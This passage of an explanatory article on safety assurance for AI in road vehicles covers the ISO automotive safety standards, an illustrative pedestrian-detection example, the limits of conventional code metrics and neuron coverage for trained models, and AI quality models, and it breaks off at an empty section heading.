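# Safety and quality assurance of AI in road vehicles: what to measure across the lifecycle

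## AI in road vehicles and the standards that govern its safety

Safety assurance of artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles means showing with evidence that a car whose functions depend on trained models poses no unreasonable risk to the people in and around it. Carmakers use these models to find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images, to predict what other road users will do, and increasingly to choose the car's path. Engineers do not write the rules a trained model follows, so metrics designed for hand-written code are of little use for predicting how the model will behave. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers different parts of the safety work in three documents, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and, since December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800. These documents are voluntary in themselves, whereas the UN rules on automated driving bind manufacturers in the countries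 that apply them.

### Where learned components sit in a vehicle

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where road users will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into steering and braking. Learned components are common in perception and have spread to the later stages. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes prediction models that combine several types of neural network, lately including large language models, and end-to-end designs in which a single architecture covers the whole driving task. An end-to-end design can lack the intermediate list of objects that an assessor would otherwise use to check whether the car detected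 what was there.

Some AI in road vehicles is used for functions other than driving. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge. Drivers see such an estimate as remaining range, but the battery management system also uses it to prevent overcharging. Overcharging can overheat the cells and in extreme cases start thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

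The same component can be used in driver assistance or in an automated driving system (ADS). In driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, a human supervises and stays responsible. An ADS is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active. On the industry's scale of driving automation, levels 1 and 2 are assistance and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. The difference matters for safety because designers of an assistance function can rely on the driver to catch some of its errors, while designers of an ADS cannot assume that anyone is watching the road.

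Either kind of function has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which its designers intend it to work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-off steering feature limited to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. A performance figure means little without a stated ODD.

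### How a model gets its behaviour from data

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a pedestrian detector, engineers collect road images and have people draw a box around every pedestrian. The model processes each image and produces its own boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss function expresses the difference between the two sets of boxes as one number, and an optimisation program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many passes through the images, the weights stop changing much. The trained model, together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, is a machine learning (ML) component. An AI system is the part of the vehicle that contains one or more ML components and any safeguards around them.

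A low error on the training images is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because the model can fit peculiarities of the images it was trained on. Developers therefore hold some data back from training. They use a validation set to compare candidate models and choose settings, such as the confidence score above which a box counts as a detection. These choices gradually fit the validation set too, so the fairest estimate of error comes from a test set that has influenced no decision. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) similarly divide the data for their open-source pedestrian braking demonstrator into development, internal test and verification data. The term "validation" can confuse newcomers, because safety engineers use it to mean checking that the finished system achieves its purpose in realistic conditions.

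When hand-written software fails to respond to a person in the road, a programmer can trace the rule responsible. No line of code in a trained detector defines a pedestrian, so the usual remedy is to change the data and train the model again. Ullrich and colleagues point out that the design assumptions are then implicit in the model's architecture and training data, where a reviewer cannot read them as they would a specification. They also warn that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a specific task, changes the weights, so any proofs or validation of the original model no longer apply to the new one.

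### Three sources of harm

Skoglund and colleagues simulated hardware faults in their battery network by forcing single bits of its voltage, current and temperature inputs to stay at 0 or at 1, as a damaged circuit might. Some of these faults shifted the charge estimate markedly, and faults in the voltage signal shifted it most. The size of the input distortion poorly predicted the size of the error. Holding bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults affected the estimate least.

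A programming error is a mistake in written code, so every car with that code has it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warned owners of some Volvo plug-in hybrids and electric cars that the brakes could stop working after coasting downhill for at least 100 seconds in certain driving modes. An over-the-air update meant to repair the rear-view camera had introduced the defect.

A functional insufficiency is a limitation of specification or performance that can lead to a hazard without any fault. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reported a likely case in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It tested three 2023 models on a track at night, at 25 mph (40 km/h), with an adult dummy crossing the car's path. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much as road workers do,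 the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all under any lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run of the study except one. IIHS did not establish why the Honda and the Mazda failed, but it reported no broken part in either, so their crash prevention systems apparently worked as built but were not good enough for that clothing.

### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It deals with hardware faults and programming errors. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition, explicitly excludes the nominal performance of those systems from its scope, so how well a detector performs when it has no faults falls under another standard.

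ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. It applies where safety depends on using complex sensors and algorithms to perceive the vehicle's surroundings. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not cyberattacks.

A team that applies ISO 26262 alone can overlook a SOTIF hazard. The risk rating in ISO 26262 combines the severity of possible injuries, the frequency of the situation (exposure) and people's ability to avert the harm (controllability). The result is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D or "quality management" (QM), which requires only ordinary quality work. Abbaspour and colleagues rated a hands-off feature that switches on by mistake on a road beside a motorway. Injuries could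 be severe, but the situation was uncommon and the driver could normally regain control, so the rating was QM. They also assessed the feature under SOTIF, where the trigger was a perception component that placed the car on the wrong road without any fault. This assessment left out exposure and considered only whether severity and controllability were above their zero classes. Both were, so the remaining risk had to be assessed further.

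ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address its functional insufficiencies. It applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds, and it concentrates on machine learning. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. Skoglund and colleagues likewise used ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262, but not ISO 21448, for their battery estimator, which has no complex sensors. Within the AI system, they apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model and ISO 26262 to the conventional code that prepares its inputs.

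The main clauses of the 172-page document cover safety management, the assurance argument, safety requirements, design measures, data, testing, safety analysis, operation and confidence in development tools. Each clause ends with its work products, the records that the step must produce. The document omits hazard analysis because ISO leaves it to the vehicle-level work under the two older standards.

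The document also sets no numerical threshold, such as a detection rate or error rate, for accepting a component, though an annex presents typical performance metrics for machine learning. ISO explains in the introduction that the applications of AI and their safety requirements vary too widely, and the state of the art changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. The document instead offers principles that each project uses to build its own argument that its AI system is safe.

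This is a fair reason, but it leaves every project with a task that is easy to get wrong. As a proof of concept, Abbaspour and colleagues wrote requirements for the component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. One of them requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation. If the component delivers five results a second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, it will produce 180,000 results in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. Unless the two limits count different things, the second is 1,800 times stricter than the first.

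*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles. Its two main concerns are slow responses and value alignment, which is roughly whether a model's behaviour fits human values. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment.

ISO is preparing a successor to the 2024 edition, which it marked for revision in February 2026. It has since abandoned a plan to reissue that edition as a two-part specification, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full International Standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements and the safety lifecycle, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at an early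 stage, so the 2024 edition remains the one to use. ISO 21448 is also under revision, and the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8 went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Safety arguments that cite these documents should record the edition.

### The lifecycle in outline

The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 has many activities and loops. Reduced to its main steps, it looks like this:

1. Requirements: engineers work out from the vehicle's hazards what the AI system must achieve, and in which ODD.
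2. Data: they specify, collect, label and check the datasets.
3. Training: they fit candidate models and select one.
4. Testing: they measure the ML component on data that played no part in its development.
5. Integration: they build the component into the AI system and the vehicle, and test the whole.
6. Release: the manufacturer decides whether the evidence supports use on public roads.
7. Operation: it monitors the vehicles in service.
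8. Update: it changes the AI system where necessary and approves it again before the new version reaches the road.

Teams often have to return to earlier development steps, as suitable training data may be hard to find or the model may generalise poorly to new conditions. In such cases, Skoglund and colleagues expect teams to change the requirements or the system around the model, for instance by narrowing the operating conditions or adding a second type of sensor.

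### The running example: a pedestrian detector

The example here is an invented camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers automatic emergency braking. All figures are illustrative. A camera behind the windscreen delivers 20 images, or frames, per second. The ML component draws boxes around pedestrians in each frame, attaches confidence scores, and estimates whether a pedestrian's path will cross the car's. A separate safeguard in ordinary code passes a braking request to the brakes only if the detection has persisted over several frames. The ML component and this safeguard together make up the AI system. The ODD is urban and suburban roads at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow or dense fog. The driver stays responsible throughout. Emergency braking falls outside levels 1 to 5 because it acts only for a moment, but ISO 21448 expressly covers emergency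 intervention systems.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, before it must brake. In that time the camera delivers about 26 frames, all part of one encounter. Missing the pedestrian in one frame may do no harm, but if the system misses them in all 26, the car can no longer stop in time.

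Missing a pedestrian is one of the detector's two ways to fail. Real systems have become better at avoiding this failure, but they started from a low base. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, reports tests of four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph. At night, the cars avoided 60% of collisions with a crossing dummy, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests. High-visibility clothing had inconsistent effects at night, ranging from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. Earlier research cited by IIHS found that, on real roads, pedestrian braking systems cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made a negligible difference in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

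The detector can also trigger braking when there is no obstacle, which can cause a rear-end collision. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled up to 421,078 cars and pickups because front-camera software could apply the brakes unexpectedly (NHTSA, 2026). By late April, the company had received 376 reports, including four rear-end collisions and four injuries (Consumer Reports, 2026). "Front-camera software" could mean a trained model or ordinary code, so the case illustrates the harm from unexpected braking but doesn't establish whether AI caused it.

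For any given model, the two failures trade off against each other. If engineers lower the confidence score that counts as a detection, the system catches more half-hidden pedestrians but also brakes for more shadows and signposts. An hour of driving produces 72,000 frames, nearly all with nobody in the car's path, so if one frame in a thousand contained a false detection, the persistence check would have to reject about 72 of them an hour.

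## What conventional software metrics can and cannot show about a learned component

The pedestrian detector combines a trained model with ordinary code, such as the persistence check. Automotive engineers have measured hand-written code for decades, and their tools can also measure the program that runs a neural network, but the results can be very good regardless of the network's weights.

### Complexity limits and coding rules

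Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function it equals the number of decisions plus one, so a function with three if-statements scores 4. A high score suggests the function may be hard to test and maintain. The Hersteller-Initiative Software (HIS), a group of German carmakers, set limits for this and other properties of source code. MathWorks' *HIS Code Complexity Metrics* lists the recommended limits for each function: a cyclomatic complexity of at most 10, at most 80 paths, at most 50 instructions and no "goto" statements. It also lists a recommended comment density of at least 20% in each file.

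SciTools' *HIS (Hersteller-Initiative Software) metrics* describes a fuller set, which also counts changed statements and violations of coding rules from MISRA, an industry body. These rules restrict constructs in C and C++ that often lead to errors. Few violations are evidence that programmers avoided those constructs, but the function may still do the wrong thing. Assessors should also check which limits a tool applied, because SciTools' product accepts a cyclomatic complexity of up to 20 by default, twice the HIS limit.

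Carmakers commonly require suppliers to meet fixed HIS limits on code metrics. *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development* (Heidrich, Kläs and colleagues, 2021) criticises this practice. Code that a tool generates from a design model can score badly without doing harm, because developers maintain the model, not the code. MISRA's guidelines for C++ recommend using metrics to find code that needs extra review, but leave the choice of metrics and thresholds to the industry, organisation or project.

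A neural network can easily meet the limits on conventional software metrics, but this gives an assessor very little information about the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. A programmer can write this as a few short loops, with the weights in a separate data file. Replacing every weight in a detector with a random number would make it useless, but would not change the code's complexity, comment density or rule violations.

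### What code coverage measures

Coverage metrics measure how thoroughly tests exercise the code. ISO 26262 recommends three for testing software units. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they reach. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

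Suppose the safeguard requests braking if A and (B or C) holds. A means that the detection has persisted, B that the pedestrian's path will cross the car's, and C that the pedestrian is already in the car's lane. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | A: persisted | B: paths cross | C: in lane | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | do not brake |
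| 3 | yes | no | no | do not brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Test 1 alone can execute every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together reach both branches. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, so the full set shows the effect of each condition. If a programmer had inverted C, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but tests 3 and 4 would fail. MC/DC can still miss an omitted condition. If the programmer had left out C, tests 1 to 3 would give full MC/DC of the remaining code, and all three would pass.

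Code coverage misses nearly everything of interest in a neural network. The inference code, which runs the trained network, contains few decisions, and a typical network sends every image through every layer. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, including three for driving, and executed 100% of the lines of code every time. Ten photographs of a street with no pedestrians could do the same for the pedestrian detector's inference code.

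### Traceability, defect counts and hardware failures

Requirements traceability means keeping records that link each hazard to a safety requirement, the requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code to its tests. These records would expose the missing condition C, because a requirement would have no code linked to it. Engineers cannot identify which of a model's weights fulfil a requirement such as "detect pedestrians at night", so they have to link it to the night images in the training and test data instead.

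Defect counts track known, unrepaired errors. A falling count is a sign of maturity, provided that testing effort has not fallen too. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why counting defects suits trained models poorly. Under ISO 26262, every failed software test is serious, because programmers can eliminate all errors on known inputs. A trained model typically gets part of its test set wrong, and retraining it to correct one image may cause an error on another. Developers therefore need error rates, broken down by how dangerous the errors are.

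Hardware engineers already accept failure rates above zero, since random faults in electronics are unavoidable. ISO 26262 gives them three metrics:

- The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot lead straight to a hazard, either because the fault is harmless on its own or because a safety mechanism catches it.
- The latent-fault metric is the share of this remainder that does not stay hidden until another fault makes it dangerous.
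- The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures is the average probability per hour, over the vehicle's operating life, that such faults violate a safety goal.

For ASIL D, the strictest class, the targets are a single-point fault metric of at least 99%, a latent-fault metric of at least 90%, and a probability of hazardous random hardware failure of less than one in 100 million per hour. For example, if the detector's computer has 1,000 faults per billion hours and five of them lead directly to a hazard, its single-point fault metric is 99.5%.

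These metrics apply fully to the chip that runs the network and the memory that holds its weights. Electronic faults occur in individual cars at random times, so a failure rate describes them well. The model's errors need separate treatment because its weights are the same in every car. If reflective clothing causes one car to miss a pedestrian, it can do the same across the whole fleet. How often such errors occur depends on what the cars encounter.

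### The missing specification and the unreadable logic

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed all the software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262 and attributed the poor fit to two obstacles. One is the lack of a complete specification. For example, no one can list the exact conditions that make something a pedestrian. A rule that requires two arms, two legs and a standing posture excludes a wheelchair user, and a height limit of 8 feet (2.4 metres) excludes a lamp post but not a dog. The training images cannot serve as the specification either, because they are finite and may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

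The other obstacle is the lack of readable logic. Reviewers cannot spot a mistake in a long list of weights the way they can in a programmed rule.

Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share of the standard's methods that remain usable, giving "highly recommended" methods double weight. For a component with readable logic but no specification, the weighted share is about half for both verification (such as reviews and code analysis) and testing. If the component has a specification but its logic is unreadable, the share is 97% for testing but only 26% for verification. The pedestrian detector has neither readable logic nor a specification, and they give no score for that combination. The figures also count methods rather than the faults each method finds, and they come from the 2011 edition of the standard. Even so, they explain why the assurance of learned components relies so heavily on testing,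 and why that testing is weaker than it looks when nobody can fully specify the right answer.

Salay and Czarnecki first recommend avoiding machine learning where a programmed solution will do. With suitable sensors, engineers can specify and program "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", but they can't do the same for "Detect pedestrians within 10 metres". For requirements like the second, Salay and Czarnecki propose specifying the data and writing the strongest partial specification possible. For example, a pedestrian should still be classified as a pedestrian if the image shifts by one pixel. Testers can check that rule on any number of images without labelling them first.

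### Where the conventional measures apply in full

Much of an ML component is ordinary code. Pre-processing crops and scales the camera image and converts its colours. If a programmer swaps the red and blue channels, the model receives images unlike those it was trained on and may miss pedestrians without raising an error. Post-processing removes duplicate bounding boxes, and a mistake there could delete the box around a child standing in front of an adult. Reviews, coding rules, complexity limits and MC/DC are worth applying to this code. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, to help teams separate this code from the learned part.

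The inference engine, the library that does the network's arithmetic on the car's chip, also has a clear specification. For given weights and a given image, engineers can calculate the correct output to within a rounding tolerance and compare the engine's result with it. A match shows that the car runs the model its developers trained, but not that the model is good.

Tests of interfaces and resource use apply directly to learned components, according to Salay and Czarnecki. Engineers can calculate how much memory the weights need and measure whether the detector finishes each frame within the 50 milliseconds before the next one arrives. Fault-injection tests need adapting, for instance to alter weights at random. Tools also need checking, because an error in the training framework or in the program that converts the model for the car can damage the model even if the vehicle's own code is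 correct.

### Neuron coverage and the search for faults

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron is a small computing unit in a neural network that produces a number for each input. Testers scale this number to between 0 and 1 and count the neuron as covered if the scaled number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons covered.

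*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. For one image, four neurons are active at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. At a threshold of 0.75, only one is active and coverage drops to 1/6, or 17%. Coverage depends heavily on this threshold, which has no obvious correct value. It also accumulates across inputs, so if a second image activated two more neurons at the 0.75 threshold, coverage would rise to 3/6, or 50%.

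Neuron coverage was harder to satisfy than code coverage. In *DeepXplore*, ten inputs executed all the code but covered no more than 34% of the neurons in any network, and between 2.5% and 3.9% in the driving networks. The evidence that neuron coverage helped to find faults was weaker. Pei and colleagues searched for inputs on which networks trained for the same task disagreed. In three runs on handwritten digits, making neuron coverage a goal of the search produced more varied inputs but fewer disagreements, 776 instead of 871 in one run. They preferred the more varied inputs, reasoning that many disagreements can share one cause.

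*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from adversarial search, which looks for small input changes that make a network fail, rather than from high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports correlations of -0.16 to -0.29 between neuron coverage and a standard robustness score, so higher coverage went with slightly lower robustness.

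In a much larger experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to two adversarial search methods to activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They checked whether the networks failed more often on suites with higher coverage. Only two of 64 correlations were strong and positive, both on the same digit-recognition network, and 33 were negative. For the two networks that steer a car, no correlation exceeded 0.30.

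Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined images from *DeepXplore* and a related tool and found driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. However, the added term competed with the search for failures. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its heaviest setting, which may explain some of the negative correlations. The experiment is still strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target.

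*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) directly compared coverage-driven search with adversarial methods that follow the network's gradients, and found coverage-driven search less effective.

Researchers responded with new coverage criteria, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many variants. One adapts MC/DC to neurons in neighbouring layers. Another, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely neurons' outputs vary across a test set and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower NLC. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and -10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and -5 reduces it to 62.5.

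NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that did not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when they have tested enough.

The most recent results also suggest that neuron coverage is a weak way to find faults. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on language models built on the transformer, a common network design. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The criteria were better at measuring variety, correctly reflecting the spread of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations. These models processed text, not road images, but the finding agrees with the earlier work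 on vision. A team could reasonably use neuron coverage to notice that its test images are too alike, but it should not treat a high figure as evidence that the detector is safe.

### Surprise adequacy and mutation testing

Surprise adequacy compares a test input with the training data. Engineers record how the neurons respond to the training images, then measure how far the response to a new image lies from those records. To turn this distance into a coverage figure, they choose an upper limit, divide the range below it into intervals and count the intervals that contain at least one test. If the tests fall into six of ten intervals, surprise coverage is 60%. The measure can help a team choose which unlabelled images to label first. However, the network can still give a wrong answer for an unsurprising image, and changing the upper limit changes the score.

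Mutation testing measures how well tests catch errors. In ordinary software, a tool inserts small errors into the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and counts how many of the altered programs the tests detect. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes a version called DeepMutation that alters a trained model directly. A later tool, DeepCrime, imitates common developer mistakes.

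Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to create 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The standard test set exposed 44 of them. A second set, with slight adversarial changes that did not alter the original model's answers, exposed 46. The difference is too small to favour either set. More importantly, the standard test set missed 57 faulty versions, although some of these may have worked as well as the original.

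To apply mutation testing to the pedestrian detector, a team could remove half the night-time pedestrians from the training data, retrain the model several times and see whether the test results get clearly worse. If they do not, either the model did not need those images or the test set is too weak at night to reveal the loss. Mutation testing is more useful than neuron coverage because it links the score to a mistake that developers could make. However, it takes a lot of computation, since each mutant made this way requires new training runs, and it covers only the mistakes that someone thought to imitate.

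### Which measures transfer to a trained model

| Conventional metric | What it shows | Does it transfer to the trained model? | What must replace or supplement it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity and other HIS limits | Whether people can readily test and maintain the code | No; the weights do not affect the score | Measured performance on independent test data |
| Coding-rule violations | Whether programmers avoided error-prone constructs | No | Checks on the data and the training process |
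| Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage | How thoroughly tests exercise the code's statements and decisions | No; a few images can execute all the inference code | Coverage of the ODD by test data, with mutation testing to find weak test sets |
| Requirements traceability | Whether every requirement has code and tests | In part; the links cannot reach individual weights | Links from requirements to data specifications, datasets and test results |
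| Defect counts | How many known errors await repair | In part; single errors rarely have a local repair | Error rates by severity and driving condition |
| Hardware failure metrics | Whether random electronic faults are rare enough and safety mechanisms catch them | No, but they apply in full to the chip and memory | Error rates per encounter, with the conditions stated |
| Memory use and execution time | Whether the software fits the computer and finishes on time | Yes | Nothing, but engineers must measure on the car's own hardware |

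## Which quality characteristics to evaluate

After setting aside code metrics, an assessor has to decide which properties of the trained model to measure instead. A quality model helps by listing and defining quality characteristics, the properties by which engineers specify and judge a product. A team can compare its own requirements with the list to find what it has left out. But the team can't tell from the list which omissions would hurt someone, so for a car, the selection has to start from the hazards.

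### The general standards

The best-known quality model is ISO/IEC 25010, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for software products of every kind. Its 2023 edition has nine characteristics, including reliability, security and maintainability, each with several sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, extends the model to AI systems. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), has the same text, with clauses on six product sub-characteristics that are new or altered for AI. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has circulated a draft second edition, and CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) defines the six roughly as follows:

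- Functional correctness is the degree to which the system gives correct results with the precision needed. A note adds that machine learning models do not usually achieve this in all circumstances.
- Functional adaptability is the degree to which the system can accurately learn from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use this in later predictions.
- Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances".
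- Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned.
- User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in good time.
- Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.

The definition of robustness is too loose to use for cars. No test can cover "any circumstances", and the definition compares a system only with its own level of correctness. A detector that missed 30% of pedestrians in sunshine and 30% in rain would count as perfectly robust, so a robustness requirement should also set a minimum level of performance.

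Functional adaptability should not be maximised either, as CEN warns that more of it is not necessarily better. A pedestrian detector that kept learning in each car would soon differ from the one its developers tested. In the running example, the detector's weights therefore stay fixed on the road, and the developers adapt it by retraining it centrally and approving the new version.

National standards bodies voted on the draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, and CEN plans to publish the new edition in July 2027. Until then the current edition, from 2023, applies. The draft adds a separate model for AI services and a sub-characteristic for environmental sustainability. More usefully for carmakers, it makes safety a product characteristic of its own, as ISO/IEC 25010:2023 does, with sub-characteristics such as fail-safe behaviour and hazard warning. The current edition treats safety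 as part of quality in use, under "freedom from risk".

A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), explains how to evaluate each characteristic but sets no thresholds. For robustness, it advises evaluators to first describe a bounded domain of normal operation, which for a car would be the ODD. They then check that the datasets cover this domain, test the system across it, and stress it with rare and abnormal events to find where it fails. ISO/IEC has marked the document for revision, so its clause numbers may change.

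### Properties of the component and properties of the car

A supplier that delivers only the detector cannot measure everything on the ISO/IEC list. Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2026) object in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes attributes of the whole system with attributes of the ML component. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share its environment and resources with other products without harming them. Nobody can tell whether the pedestrian detector slows the lane-keeping software until both run on the same computer. The supplier can still work to a requirement derived from co-existence, such as a limit on memory and processing time.

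Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a quality model limited to what a component developer can test. They collected 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier studies and merged the duplicates, which left 80 groups. They judged 44 of these testable on the component and, after further merging and discussion, ended with 30 attributes in seven categories: behaviour analysis, confidence, consistency, continued operation, maintenance and evolution, responsible AI, and security and privacy. They define robustness in terms a tester can check, as preserving functional correctness "under specified fault modes or conditions".

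The separation is useful when one company trains the AI model and another builds the car, because it makes clear who must produce which evidence. The quality model is less useful for choosing safety measurements, because "Health and safety risk consideration" is only one of its 30 attributes, in the same category as economic risk and inclusivity. For a function that brakes to avoid hitting people, health and safety should determine which of the other attributes matter.

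### The properties in ISO/PAS 8800

In principle, ISO/PAS 8800 selects the quality characteristics to evaluate. It describes safety-related properties that, according to ISO, developers can use to build a convincing claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Annex D, a two-page informative annex, covers them in detail. ISO describes the properties as a subset of those in ISO/IEC 22989, a general standard on AI terminology. That standard's section on trustworthiness covers robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness.

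Companies that apply ISO/PAS 8800 choose different properties. Abbaspour and colleagues use robustness, reliability, and bias and fairness. The simulation company Ansys gives generalisation (how well a model performs on data it has not seen), robustness and explainability as examples. Only robustness appears in both lists, and neither list is complete. It would be safer for a team to consider all the properties above, add generalisation, and record why it drops any of them.

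Abbaspour and colleagues also show how to turn a property into a requirement. For the component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD, their robustness requirement is that accuracy falls by less than 1% under position errors of 5 metres, blurred or noisy camera frames, and light to moderate rain or fog. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) gives an example closer to pedestrian detection, applying the framework to a machine-learned object detector.

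### Where the standard measures break down

The usual measure of a quality characteristic may not work for a trained model. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) tested this using automated driving as an example. The ISO/IEC quality standards of the time built their measures from 366 basic quantities, such as the number of failures during an observation period. The paper checked each quantity against four weaknesses of trained models: missing requirements, missing design specifications, lack of robustness and lack of transparency.

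Of the 1,464 combinations, 20 caused problems. The two largest gaps were missing requirements, with eight, and lack of robustness, with seven. The overall share, 1.4%, gives every quantity equal weight, although some of the affected ones are central to safety. For instance, functional correctness was 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. For emergency braking, B has no definite value, because detecting an old person, a child and someone behind an umbrella could count as one function or three. A is uncertain too, because a slight change in the image can turn a correct result into an incorrect one.

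Failure counts come out too low when dangerous situations are too rare to occur during the test. Kuwajima and colleagues propose describing the expected environment explicitly, for example as shares of day, night, fine weather and rain, and setting the required performance for each combination of these conditions. They also want quality measures for training and test data, because the existing data-quality standard covered data stored in a product, such as customers' addresses.

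### What practitioners test

Many teams measure accuracy and little else. Lewis and colleagues asked practitioners which properties they usually test, or should test, and received 128 answers from 22 people. Accuracy and closely related scores made up 24 of them, or about 19%. Latency and bias had seven mentions each, robustness five, fairness two and uncertainty one. Yet the same people rated robustness among the five most important of the 30 attributes in the model.

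The survey is too small to support precise percentages, and a few talkative participants could have supplied many of the answers. Lewis and colleagues chose the participants from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation, so the results may not apply to carmakers. The wording "do you (or should you)" also mixes habits with opinions. These objections don't remove the contrast between how highly people rated robustness and how seldom they thought to mention it.

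*Requirements and software engineering for automotive perception systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies in the car industry. The interviewees considered performance, reliability, robustness, user comfort and safety important, but they had difficulty writing requirements in advance and often relied on driving scenarios and ODDs instead. They also found it hard to quantify quality requirements and to break down requirements for the vehicle into requirements for its parts. This agrees with Kuwajima and colleagues' analysis: engineers know that robustness matters, but they lack a specification to measure it against.

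### Selecting characteristics for the pedestrian detector

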